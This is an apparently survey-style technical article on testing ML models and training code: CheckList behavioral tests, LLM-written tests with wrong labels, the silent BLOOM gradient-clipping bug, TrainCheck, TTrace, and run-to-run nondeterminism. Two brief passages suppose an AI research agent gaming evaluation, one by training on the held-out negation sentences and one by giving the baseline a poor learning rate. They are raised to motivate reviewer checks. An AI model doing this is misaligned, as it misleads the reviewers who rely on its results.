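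Some tests covered behaviors that the researchers had not thought of, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about, planned to fix them, and intended to keep using CheckList. The paper does not report how many bugs the team found. The study also had no comparison group, so five hours of testing without CheckList might have found some of them too.

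In the second study, eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing BERT on question pairs. Six worked unaided as a comparison group, six received a list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template tools. All eighteen wrote only minimum functionality tests.

| Average per person | Unaided | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
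| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The group with the full tools wrote more than twice as many tests as the unaided group and found almost three times as many bugs. Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of capabilities alone, which takes almost no effort to use. The templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but helped each person find fewer than one additional bug on average.

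The groups were small, and participants rated the severity of the bugs they found. When someone who had written no tests rated the bugs again, the overall results were nearly identical.

### How newer models do

Simple templates have become much easier for language models. In *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o failed only 2.2% of the sentiment examples from templates written by people.

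Negation still causes failures in other settings. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be correct, but the eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

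The comparison leaves out stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. These rates are also a poor estimate of how often negation causes errors in ordinary use, because few people would ask such a question.

In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) applied CheckList-style tests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o classified 90% to 94% of the original chat messages correctly and passed 84% to 88% of the tests that changed them. Each test had only 50 items, so one message accounts for two percentage points.

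A hosted model's results can also change between runs. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 suites of everyday tasks once a day for two weeks in August 2026, for less than $50 per run. Scores varied enough that the three best models often swapped places.

### Tests written by language models

Xing and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about an hour to write five to seven good templates covering one or two capabilities. To save time, researchers have handed more of this work to language models. In *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) grouped Amazon reviews by topic and had a model write minimum functionality tests for each group. This approach would suit the review example well.

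If a model writes both a test sentence and its expected answer, something else has to check the answer. For *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), GPT-3.5 wrote messages to test hate speech detectors, and a second model checked them. In *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), a language model writes a large test set, a program narrows it to the hard cases, and people look for patterns in the failures and verify them.

Agreement between models is a weaker check than human review. For *Maya a1* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B wrote the test items, including some with negations, and labeled them again without seeing the original labels. Only items with matching labels were kept. The paper acknowledges that this filter cannot remove Qwen's consistent errors, and that the tests therefore measure agreement with Qwen.

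A more serious problem is that AutoTestForge's filter keeps wrongly labeled examples. Five small classifiers predict the label of each example, and the final step discards an example only if all five agree with its expected label. This removes easy examples, but good classifiers will disagree with a wrong label. GPT-4o's failure rate on sentiment rose from 2.2% on the human templates to 37.4% after AutoTestForge expanded them. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so some of that increase may come from wrongly labeled tests.

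### How often the expected answer is wrong

The published error rates vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

- Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had language models write 16,669 benchmark questions. Their checks removed 3.5% of the questions by GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those by a Qwen model, for reasons that included ambiguity and wrong answers.
- Yoon and colleagues generated 126,756 negated questions with grammatical rules, and a language model rejected 17.1% of them. Most of the rejected questions used "never", which can change a question's meaning by adding a sense of time. On a sample of 240 questions, three human annotators agreed unanimously only 77% of the time on whether the negation applied to the whole question.
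- Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 invariance and directional tests on three models, which failed 18% of them. The researchers examined 967 failures by hand and judged 62% to be real.
- *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) reports that about 95.7% of the failures found by its automatic tests were real.

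In the study by Cho and colleagues, false alarms most often came from changing the text too much or too little. One program's "typo" turned "capital" into "apitpul", which even a person might not recognize.

Wrong expected answers matter more as models improve. If 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no tests have the wrong expected answer, a model that misjudges 40% of all questions will fail about 410 tests, and 30 of those failures will be false alarms. A model that misjudges 2% will fail about 68, of which 49 will be false alarms. Anyone testing a strong model should read the failures before reporting a failure rate.

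People can reasonably disagree about the right label for some test sentences. "This aircraft is not private" is neutral as a factual statement, but a passenger who had paid for a private plane would mean it as a complaint. Racharak and colleagues count it as an error that GPT-4o rated "I'm really hungry" neutral and "I'm really starving" negative, although starving is worse than being hungry. One of their negation tests changes "common" to "not uncommon", which barely changes the meaning. If the expected answer is the opposite of the original one, a model that understands the sentence will fail the test.

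The results table in CheckList's own paper gives the expected label of "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." as negative, when it should be positive. This may only be a misprint, but it shows how easily a wrong label can get past careful authors.

### Narrow templates and public tests

Passing a test provides little evidence about sentences built differently. RoBERTa failed only 2.6% of examples like "The food is not poor", but 30.2% when neutral words came between the negation and the word it negated. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about fairness. The commercial services correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral, but this shows only that they were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

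A model can also pass a consistency test when its original answer is wrong, as happened in about 27% of the tests that Cho and colleagues ran.

Public tests can also lose value if they enter a model's training data. CheckList's tests have been freely available since 2020, so a newer model may do well on them partly because it has seen them. Cho and colleagues suspected that this had happened with their datasets, because the models sometimes did too well on badly garbled questions.

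An AI research agent that can read the 200 negation sentences can lower the failure rate even more directly, by adding them to the training set. The rate could then fall close to zero without the model improving on other negations. The reviewer should write new templates after the agent has finished and keep them where the agent can't read them.

### Which research claims a suite can test

A behavioral suite works well for checking claims about a capability. If the agent reports that its classifier understands negation, a reviewer with only the finished model can refute the claim within minutes using a few varied templates. The expected answers also do not come from the agent's dataset, so the tests can catch errors in its labels. If the loading code swaps neutral and positive in most files, the held-out labels are wrong in the same way as the training labels, and accuracy looks normal. But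 the classifier will call "This is a great kettle" neutral, which a minimum functionality test would catch.

A milder labeling fault may not change what the classifier learns enough for CheckList to detect it. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that CheckList cannot be used directly to find labeling errors or problems with data versions. It also cannot confirm the claimed two-point gain, which is in average accuracy on real reviews.

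Claims about why a method works are harder to test. The agent might explain, for example, that filtering helps because unhelpful reviews confuse the classifier about negation. A higher failure rate on negation after filtering would count strongly against that explanation. A lower rate would be consistent with it, but a longer training run or a lucky seed could also produce that result. To separate these explanations, the reviewer would have to change the training, for example by comparing filtering with random removal of the same number of reviews, using several seeds for each.

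Researchers who look inside a model can still disagree about why it fails. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open models have components that process negation correctly, but that attention in later layers overrides them with simple shortcuts. Switching off this attention greatly improved accuracy. Yoon and colleagues instead trace many failures to the negation mechanism itself, which can be too weak to suppress an answer the model is confident in. Either fault would lead a model to answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain, so a behavioral test could not distinguish them.

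## Silent training errors, from BLOOM-176B to bug catalogues

A behavioral test needs a trained model, and by the time one exists, a fault in the training code may have wasted months of computing. This nearly happened in 2022 to BLOOM-176B, an open language model with 176 billion learned numbers, called weights. Its training took three and a half months on 384 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. For 10 days, a bug damaged the model while the loss looked normal. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this error and 87 others, and presents TrainCheck, a tool for catching such errors during training.

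### How copies of the same weights drifted apart

BLOOM was far too large for one GPU, so BigScience, the research project that trained it, spread each copy of the model over 48. One method it used was tensor parallelism, which splits a layer's weights among several GPUs. The LayerNorm layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, are too small to be worth splitting. They hold less than 1% of the weights, so every GPU in a group keeps a full copy of them. These copies start equal and should stay equal, because each training step should change them in the same way.

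The bug was in gradient clipping. The gradient tells the training program how to change each weight to lower the loss. Its overall size, called the norm, sometimes jumps, and clipping then shrinks the whole gradient to prevent a harmful step. If g is the gradient and c the largest norm allowed,

g_clipped = g × min(1, c / ‖g‖).

The software should count each duplicated weight once when it computes the gradient norm, but when it clips, it has to shrink the gradient for every copy. The conference slides by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues show that the code skipped duplicates during clipping, so only the first GPU in each group clipped the gradients of its LayerNorm weights.

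Suppose the gradient norm is 2, the clipping limit is 1, and the gradient for one LayerNorm weight is 0.5. The first GPU clips that gradient to 0.25, while the others use 0.5. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.01, the copies of the weight differ by 0.0025 after one step, and later clipped steps can widen the gap.

Each GPU could continue with its own version, so the program raised no error and the loss showed no sign of the problem. The divergence would have caused trouble when someone merged the parts of the model into one file, which holds only one version of each weight. Engineers do this when training ends or when they change how the model is spread over the GPUs. BLOOM's team found the divergence earlier, by luck, while investigating another problem.

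Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model to measure the harm. Merging the diverged weights raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

The faulty code belonged to DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* says the optimizer, the part that applies gradients to the weights, was written at the last moment and needed various fixes. The log of *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, the DeepSpeed change that added the optimizer, has several entries about clipping. *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect grad_norm* describes a related error found later, in which DeepSpeed counted only the first GPU's gradients when it computed the norm for a group containing both split and duplicated weights. A norm that is too small leads to too little clipping.

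### How long the repair took

Accounts differ on how long the problem took to find and fix. The introduction to *Training with Confidence* gives 12 days to diagnose and resolve it. The paper's case study gives 10 days until detection and nine more to merge the weights and limit the damage. The slides give 10 days and then four more.

The project's records support the shorter figure for a first repair. Training began on March 11, 2022. On March 24, thomasw21 (2022) proposed code in *Sync layer norm* that averaged the copies whenever the model processed a batch. A colleague described it as a workaround until the team could fix the full-precision weights, and on March 25 thomasw21 planned to restart training. If the 10 days are counted from the start of training, the workaround came about four days after the discovery. The nine days may include the later work on the weights.

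The first version of the workaround also had a bug. It averaged the copies by adding them up and dividing by their number, but the addition overwrote the stored weights. In a group of four GPUs, a weight of 1.0 would have become 4.0 after the first pass and 16.0 after the second. A test crashed when it resumed training from a saved model, and thomasw21 changed the code to add up temporary copies instead.

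### What the bug catalogues count

Hugging Face's account of BLOOM describes the training as "surprisingly smooth and without major problems" and leaves out the clipping bug. Researchers therefore cannot rely on published accounts of training runs to learn how common such errors are, and they mostly search users' public bug reports instead.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes: 70 from GitHub, 16 from forums such as Stack Overflow, and two from industrial reports. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers PyTorch's compiler. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covers software that spreads training over many GPUs.

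| Study | Sample | How it sorts the bugs | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Zhou and colleagues | 88 silent errors from GitHub, forums and industry | By location | User code 32%, framework 32%, mathematical operations 12%, hardware 12%, compiler 8%, other 4% |
| Li and colleagues | 116 confirmed bugs from PyTorch's GitHub page | By part of the compiler | Operators 37.9%, memory 33.6%, graph construction 19.8%, the rest other |
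| Jiang, Fu and colleagues | 11 reported bugs and three new ones in two NVIDIA libraries | By type of mistake | Wrong computation 8, wrong communication 4, missing communication 2 |

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* sorts bugs by symptom, building on a taxonomy by Tambon and colleagues. Its nine categories include wrong gradients, wrong outputs and models that change when saved and reloaded. The schemes sort bugs by different criteria, so their percentages can't be combined. The BLOOM error would count as a framework bug in the first study, probably as a wrong computation in the third, and as a wrong gradient when sorted by symptom.

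The samples also leave out many errors, because somebody has to notice a silent error before reporting it, and the researchers then keep only the reports they can understand. Li and colleagues started with 2,542 issues, of which 253 concerned wrong outputs. From these they dropped 93 that developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates and 10 without a clear cause. These exclusions make the remaining 116 cases reliable, but few of them will be bugs that are hard to diagnose.

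Bug reports on GitHub also overrepresent faults in shared libraries, because one of a library's many users may eventually report a bug. Researchers who find a mistake in their own script usually have no public page to report it on, so they just fix it. Stack Overflow collects mistakes in users' own code, but many come from beginners. The 32% for user code therefore describes this sample and could be far from the share in ordinary research. An AI research agent that writes a new script for every experiment would probably have a higher share.

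### Faults in compilers, libraries and hardware

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, turns a model into instructions that run faster and should give the same results. Li and colleagues counted 296 high-priority bug reports for PyTorch between April 2024 and April 2025. Of these, 138 concerned the compiler, and 57 of those were about wrong outputs, almost as many as were about crashes. One compiler bug prevented the language model OLMo from training properly.

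The largest subcategory, 21.6% of the 116 bugs, involved operations that change data in place. Two names in a program can refer to the same block of memory. If the program changes the numbers under one name, the compiler must account for the change under the other. If it fails to, it can keep using outdated values.

Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark, and none of those that arose when the compiler first translated a model into a graph of operations. Li and colleagues then had a language model alter existing test programs to resemble the situations that had triggered earlier bugs. This approach found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed or fixed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

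*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* uses old bug reports in a similar way. Its tool, TransFuzz, looks for functions that do the same job as one with a known bug, and has a language model write a test for each, including the expected result. For example, one report described functions that unexpectedly changed a global setting for computing gradients, so TransFuzz tested another function that manages such settings. It found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch. About three quarters had been in the library for more than three years, despite its wide use. Comparing results from a CPU and a GPU, a common way to look for errors, would have missed 96% of the new bugs.

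Hardware can also fail with or without a warning. One or two of the BLOOM team's GPUs failed each week. Each failure stopped the run, and the team lost about an hour and a half of training on average because it saved the model every three hours. Silent hardware faults can do more damage. In one case that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced, a faulty driver (the software that controls a device) lost data sent between GPUs, so even a perfect training script would have produced a wrong model on that machine.

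### How TrainCheck learns its rules

A training invariant is a rule that must hold throughout a correct training run, such as "the copies of a LayerNorm weight are equal." A violation indicates a bug, while a change in the loss could come from a bug or ordinary noise. Few engineers have time to write down all such rules for a library that changes every month, so TrainCheck infers them from programs that work.

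It first runs these programs, usually official tutorials, and records the calls to library functions and the state of the model and optimizer. Instead of storing all the weights, it stores a hash of each block of numbers, a short code that changes if any of the numbers do. TrainCheck then looks for relations of five types:

| Relation | What must be true | An error that could break it |
|---|---|---|
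| Consistent | Two values stay equal | The BLOOM bug |
| EventContain | One event happens during another | An optimizer step that updates no weights |
| APISequence | Certain calls all occur, in the right order | Forgetting to clear the previous step's gradients |
| APIArg | A call always gets the same argument, or always a different one | Several data loaders that share a seed and load identical data |
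| APIOutput | The output of a call has certain properties | An image processor that returns only the first image of each batch |

When TrainCheck finds a match for one of these relations in the recordings, it treats the match as a hypothesis and searches for cases where it holds and cases where it fails. Many useful rules fail most of the time because they apply only under certain conditions. In a recording related to BLOOM, 38 pairs of weights differed for every pair that was equal, so a tool that kept only the most frequent patterns would have discarded the rule that catches the bug.

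TrainCheck instead looks for conditions that separate the two groups. Suppose the recordings contain a LayerNorm weight on GPU 0, its copy on GPU 1, and part of a split layer on GPU 1. The first two have the same hash, and the third has a different one. In the matching pair, both weights are labeled as not split, both are on a GPU, and they are on different GPUs. TrainCheck keeps the first condition because it is false for the pairs that don't match, and drops the second because it is true for every pair. The resulting rule is that a weight labeled as not split must be equal on all GPUs in the group.

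If no condition separates the cases, TrainCheck discards the hypothesis. This removes coincidences, such as two unrelated settings that have the same value 99% of the time.

An engineer can then apply the rules to a new program. TrainCheck records only what the chosen rules need and reports any violation with the values that caused it. The rule for BLOOM came from a run on two GPUs. In the reproduced error, clipping first took effect in the second training iteration, and TrainCheck reported unequal weights in the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in a single value would have been enough to trigger the report.

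### What TrainCheck caught and missed

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, six from their catalogue and 14 others. TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one iteration after the faulty code took effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in 10 cases and a location close to the cause in the other eight. Detectors that monitored the loss and accuracy found only two errors, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. A tool that checks the dimensions of the data found one.

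Both of TrainCheck's misses could affect a research result. In the first, the software miscalculated the total number of training steps and stopped too early. Every step it ran was correct, and TrainCheck does not track plain numbers such as a step count. If this happened to only one of the two runs in the review example, the agent would be comparing models with different amounts of training. In the second, the software omitted some weights when saving the model. The training was correct, but anyone who loaded the file would evaluate a different model from the one that was trained.

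The 90% detection rate probably overstates how well TrainCheck would do on new bugs. The researchers chose errors they could reproduce and inferred the rules from the relevant library's official examples. With five randomly chosen tutorials instead, TrainCheck caught an average of 76% of the 18 errors it had detected. Bugs in unusual features were the hardest to catch. For one kind of model, only one of the 15 available tutorials could have supplied the necessary rule. Research experiments often deliberately include something new, which no tutorial covers.

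TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs. Users had already reported the symptoms on GitHub, but the causes were unknown. Finding the causes is valuable because such a report can stay open for months while nobody knows where to look.

The researchers measured false alarms on 63 programs with no known bugs. The false alarm rate was below 2% when they inferred the rules from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. If these figures are the share of rules that raise a false alarm, an engineer who uses 100 rules can expect up to two false alarms at the lower rate. An engineer who uses all of the roughly 3,000 rules that six programs can produce might get 60.

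Using rules on a different type of program did not usually increase the false alarm rate. The researchers sorted the programs into four classes and tested the rules from each class on the others. The rate rose for only one class, small convolutional networks, from 0.65% to 2.62%. For language modeling it fell from 1.54% to 0.93%, because many rules don't apply to a different type of program and so raise no alarm.

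A single report can still contain many false alarms. In one of the six new cases, the researchers applied rules from one tutorial to an unrelated language model and got 100 violations, of which 48 were false. Most of the false ones were easy to dismiss; for instance, 26 were for a missing operation that this type of model doesn't use.

The paper reports that checking 100 rules typically adds less than 2% to the running time. The worst case was 60%, for a tiny model whose steps take almost no time. The slides give a figure of up to 11% for realistic programs. Even an 11% slowdown is small compared with restarting a long run. Inferring the rules took up to 38 hours, but engineers can do this in advance and reuse the results.

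TrainCheck cannot fully check some of the places where the catalogues found bugs. It interferes with torch.compile, so it cannot follow the optimized program, and it monitors only Python code. Like a schema inferred from faulty data, its rules can also accept a bug that all of the example programs share.

### Comparing many GPUs with one

*TTrace* checks distributed training against a program for a single GPU, which Jiang, Fu and colleagues use as a trusted reference because it is much simpler. The two programs should compute the same thing, apart from rounding differences. These arise because computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits.

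It is hard to tell how large a difference rounding can explain, so TTrace first runs the reference program twice, once with the normal input and once with random changes about the size of a single rounding error. The differences between these two runs show how much the model amplifies such errors at each layer, and TTrace uses them to set the limits for the real comparison.

TTrace next gives the reference and the distributed program the same starting weights and the same data, and runs both for one iteration. The user has to describe how the program splits each layer, which lets TTrace put the pieces back together. It then compares the inputs, outputs and gradients of each part of the model. For a block of numbers A from the reference and B from the distributed program, the difference is

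relative error = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖.

Suppose the limit on relative error in one layer's output is 0.8%. An error of 0.6% could come from rounding, while one of 40% would point to a bug.

This works only if rounding errors stay small as they pass through the network. Jiang, Fu and colleagues show that they do under certain assumptions, mainly that no layer greatly amplifies a small change in its input. They prove this for newly initialized transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Under these assumptions, the expected relative error of the final output is about O(L · ε), where ε is the relative size of one rounding error and L is the number of layers, so the error grows roughly in proportion to depth. In their experiments with up to 128 layers, rounding errors stayed close to ε, while the bugs they plotted caused errors around 100 times larger.

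An early error can make every later layer look wrong. To find the source, TTrace repeats the comparison but gives each part the same artificial input in both programs. A part whose outputs still differ must contain a fault of its own.

In one example, a bug at the start of the model selected the wrong numbers for some words. The loss curves of the correct and faulty programs took 4,000 iterations, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. It detected all 11 known bugs in the test and three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed.

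The reference has to fit on one device, so engineers check a small version of a large model and may miss bugs that appear only at full size. BLOOM's team found several such problems when it first used 48 machines together. An error in code that both programs share would also go unnoticed, because both would compute the same wrong numbers.

Engineers who update existing software can sometimes require the new version to reproduce the old version's results exactly. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) describes a team that adapts PyTorch's training code for its own supercomputer and had to merge 46 updates in seven weeks. After each update, the team trains a model for 50 steps with all random choices fixed. If the loss, gradient norm or peak memory use differs at all from the previous value, the engineers search for the change responsible. This is a golden test, which Breck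 and colleagues advise against, but fixing every source of variation makes a difference much easier to interpret. The test can only detect changes, so it will miss a bug that was already in the old version.

### An optimizer with the wrong layers in the review example

One of the six bugs TrainCheck helped explain can easily occur in a small experiment. A user created the optimizer and then wrapped the model in code for multiple GPUs, which replaced the model's weights with new ones. The optimizer still held the old weights, so the model never learned anything.

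In the review example, the agent might start from a language model that someone else trained to sort text into two classes. It creates the optimizer, then replaces the last two layers with new ones for three classes. The effect would be less obvious than in the original case:

| Weights | Used by the model | Held by the optimizer | Updated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
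| Old last layers | No | Yes | No |
| New last layers | Yes | No | No |

The new layers keep their random starting values. The earlier layers can partly adapt to them, so the loss still falls, and the classifier may even memorize 30 reviews and pass the overfitting test. Its accuracy might be a few points too low, which could explain why the baseline scores 84.0% instead of the published 87.0%.

If the agent reorganizes its script while adding the filter and creates the optimizer after replacing the layers, the filtered run trains the whole model. The two-point gain could then come entirely from this accidental fix.

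TrainCheck has a rule that an optimizer step must change the model's weights. In the original case, none of them changed. Here the earlier layers do change, so a rule that is satisfied by any update would pass. The researcher needs a stricter one: every trainable weight in the model must be in the optimizer's list. In PyTorch, a few lines can check it before training starts:

```
held = {id(p) for g in optimizer.param_groups for p in g["params"]}
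missing = [name for name, p in model.named_parameters()
           if p.requires_grad and id(p) not in held]
assert not missing, missing
```

The condition `p.requires_grad` exempts layers that the agent has deliberately frozen. Checking the list is safer than checking whether each weight changed in one step, because a correct program may leave some weights unchanged when the current batch doesn't use them.

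A violation in the baseline run would invalidate the comparison, but it would not show whether filtering works. The agent would have to correct the order and retrain the baseline. If the new baseline scores about 86%, the filter no longer has a visible advantage. If both original runs had the bug, the agent would have to repeat both, because a filter that helps a partly random classifier may do nothing for a properly trained one.

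### Correct code for the wrong experiment

Training invariants concern how a program trains a model, so they can hold in an experiment whose conclusion is false. The optimizer can update the right weights even when the labels are wrong, and copies of test reviews in the training set break none of the rules above. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues also exclude poor design choices, such as an unsuitable learning rate, because they violate no exact rule. An agent could give the filtered run a well-chosen learning rate and the baseline a bad one without triggering an alert.

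The program may also test a different hypothesis from the one in the report. Suppose the agent is testing whether removing unhelpful reviews improves the classifier, and its filter removes every review that no other customer has marked as helpful. Reviews of new products have had little time to collect such marks, so the filter removes most of them, including good ones. The code does what the agent intended, and the gain in accuracy may be real. But the experiment has mainly measured the effect of training on reviews of older products, and someone checking the work can discover this only by comparing the removed reviews with the claim.

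## When identical training runs give different results

Correct training code can produce a different model each time it runs. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues measured how much the results differ. They trained six image classifiers on three public datasets, in sets of 16 runs that shared the same data, code, settings and machine. The 2,304 runs took more than six months of GPU time.

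### Sixteen runs of the same program

The researchers trained each network both with ordinary random choices and with all seeds fixed. For four of the networks, the table gives the largest gap in accuracy between the best and worst of 16 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Network | Random seeds | Fixed seeds |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 10.8 points (2.6) | 0.1 (below 0.1) |
| LeNet5 | 90.4 (38.7) | 1.2 (0.3) |
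| ResNet56 | 2.1 (0.6) | 1.9 (0.5) |
| WRN-28-10 | 2.8 (0.8) | 2.9 (0.7) |

LeNet5's huge gap comes from four runs that learned almost nothing. With fixed seeds, no run failed this way, but the two larger networks varied about as much as before.

The 2.9-point difference for WRN-28-10 is an extreme value because it compares the best and worst runs in the most variable of 11 combinations of library versions. The standard deviation of 0.7 is a better guide to how far a second run is likely to differ. The gap in accuracy on pictures of camels is even larger, at 52.4 points, but it depends on only 21 test images, of which the best run got 19 right and the worst got eight. Pham and colleagues argue that small numbers cannot explain this gap because the other classes were about the same size, but that doesn't rule out the explanation, since every class was small.

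Differences of this size can reverse a comparison. Over 16 fixed-seed runs, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run 91.4%, so a researcher who ran each network once could have concluded that ResNet38 was better.

In a 2020 survey of 901 contributors to public deep learning projects, 83.8% did not know or were unsure whether training runs with fixed seeds can differ. Only about 5% of the people invited responded, so the share may be different in the field as a whole. The researchers also checked 225 recent conference papers that involved training neural networks. In about one in five, the runs had been repeated to measure the variation.

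### Where the differences come from

Training programs use random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. They may also use them to alter examples, for instance by flipping pictures, or to switch off parts of the network temporarily, which is called dropout. Different libraries have their own random number generators, so setting one seed may not control all of them. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the starting weights but was not passed to the code that shuffled the data, so all three runs went through the examples in the same order despite having different seeds.

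The order of training examples can change even when the seed is fixed. Programs often prepare data in several parallel processes, and the process that finishes first delivers its examples first. Changing the number of GPUs can change the order too.

Rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, is a less obvious cause. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example with three numbers:

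(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. The numbers in a neural network are usually much closer in size, so the order of addition affects only the last digits. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads that work in parallel. Some operations add the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, which can vary from run to run.

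Libraries may also choose a different algorithm from one run to the next. NVIDIA's cuDNN library has several ways to compute the same operation, and a training program may time them at the start and keep the fastest. If two are about equally fast, a tiny difference in timing can decide which one the program uses.

Finally, results can differ because the hardware differs. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a processor can compute a × b + c with one rounding or two, and that the same seed produces different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Google's TPU chips avoid some of these problems. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022) that accuracy did not vary on TPUs once they fixed the seeds. However, changing only the order of the data still changed the models, even when every training step used all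 50,000 images, so that the order should not have mattered mathematically.

### Why one bit is enough

Rounding errors in the last digit can change a model's accuracy about as much as different starting weights do. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when only cuDNN's rounding varied. When all the sources varied together, it was 0.26.

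They then held everything else fixed and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The standard deviation was still 0.21 points. In one pair of runs, the accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85% after three passes through the data, although both networks finished near 90%. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a small difference can grow. The difference did not grow in a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

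Because the effects of the sources don't simply add up, removing one source may barely reduce the variation, though short training is a partial exception. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) repeated these experiments with thousands of runs. After a single pass through the data, the standard deviation was 1.33 points with all sources active and 25% to 40% lower with only one source active. The exception matters for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which often lasts only a few passes.

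### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Language models show the same pattern at a larger scale. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of a language model's loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

A stable loss does not guarantee stable benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed. Averages over many tasks can be steadier. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline's average differed by only 0.5 points across three seeds, but the new method's effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

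In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. Accuracy did not improve, so they spent weeks building five more training datasets and interpreting the differences between the resulting scores. Eventually they trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had been trying to explain, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

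One of their ideas, similar to the filter in the review example, was to select 15,607 training examples for reasoning quality. The resulting model scored 69.5, but a model trained on the same number of random examples scored 69.0.

Three runs are enough to reveal a problem like this, but not to measure it precisely. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

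Results varied less in two recent studies of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated the training on programming problems and found standard deviations of about 0.5 points or less for a model with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. *PRIOR* (2026) trained from two starting models and found standard deviations of 0.19 points for one and 1.08 for the other. Each figure also comes from only three seeds.

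Results vary more in some work by AI agents. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents tried to improve a small language model. Most standard deviations across three training seeds were between one and three points, but the largest, on programming tasks, was 6.9. For many of these tasks, a two-point gain from a single run would be weak evidence of improvement.

A standard deviation can also hide occasional very bad runs. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran each of 186 experiments with 100 different seeds. The results often did not follow a bell curve, and models that forecast time series had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers. If one run in 20 fails badly, a researcher who runs three seeds has an 86% chance of seeing no failure.

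### Different answers at temperature zero

Results can vary even when nobody trains a new model. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among them. At temperature zero it takes the most likely token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

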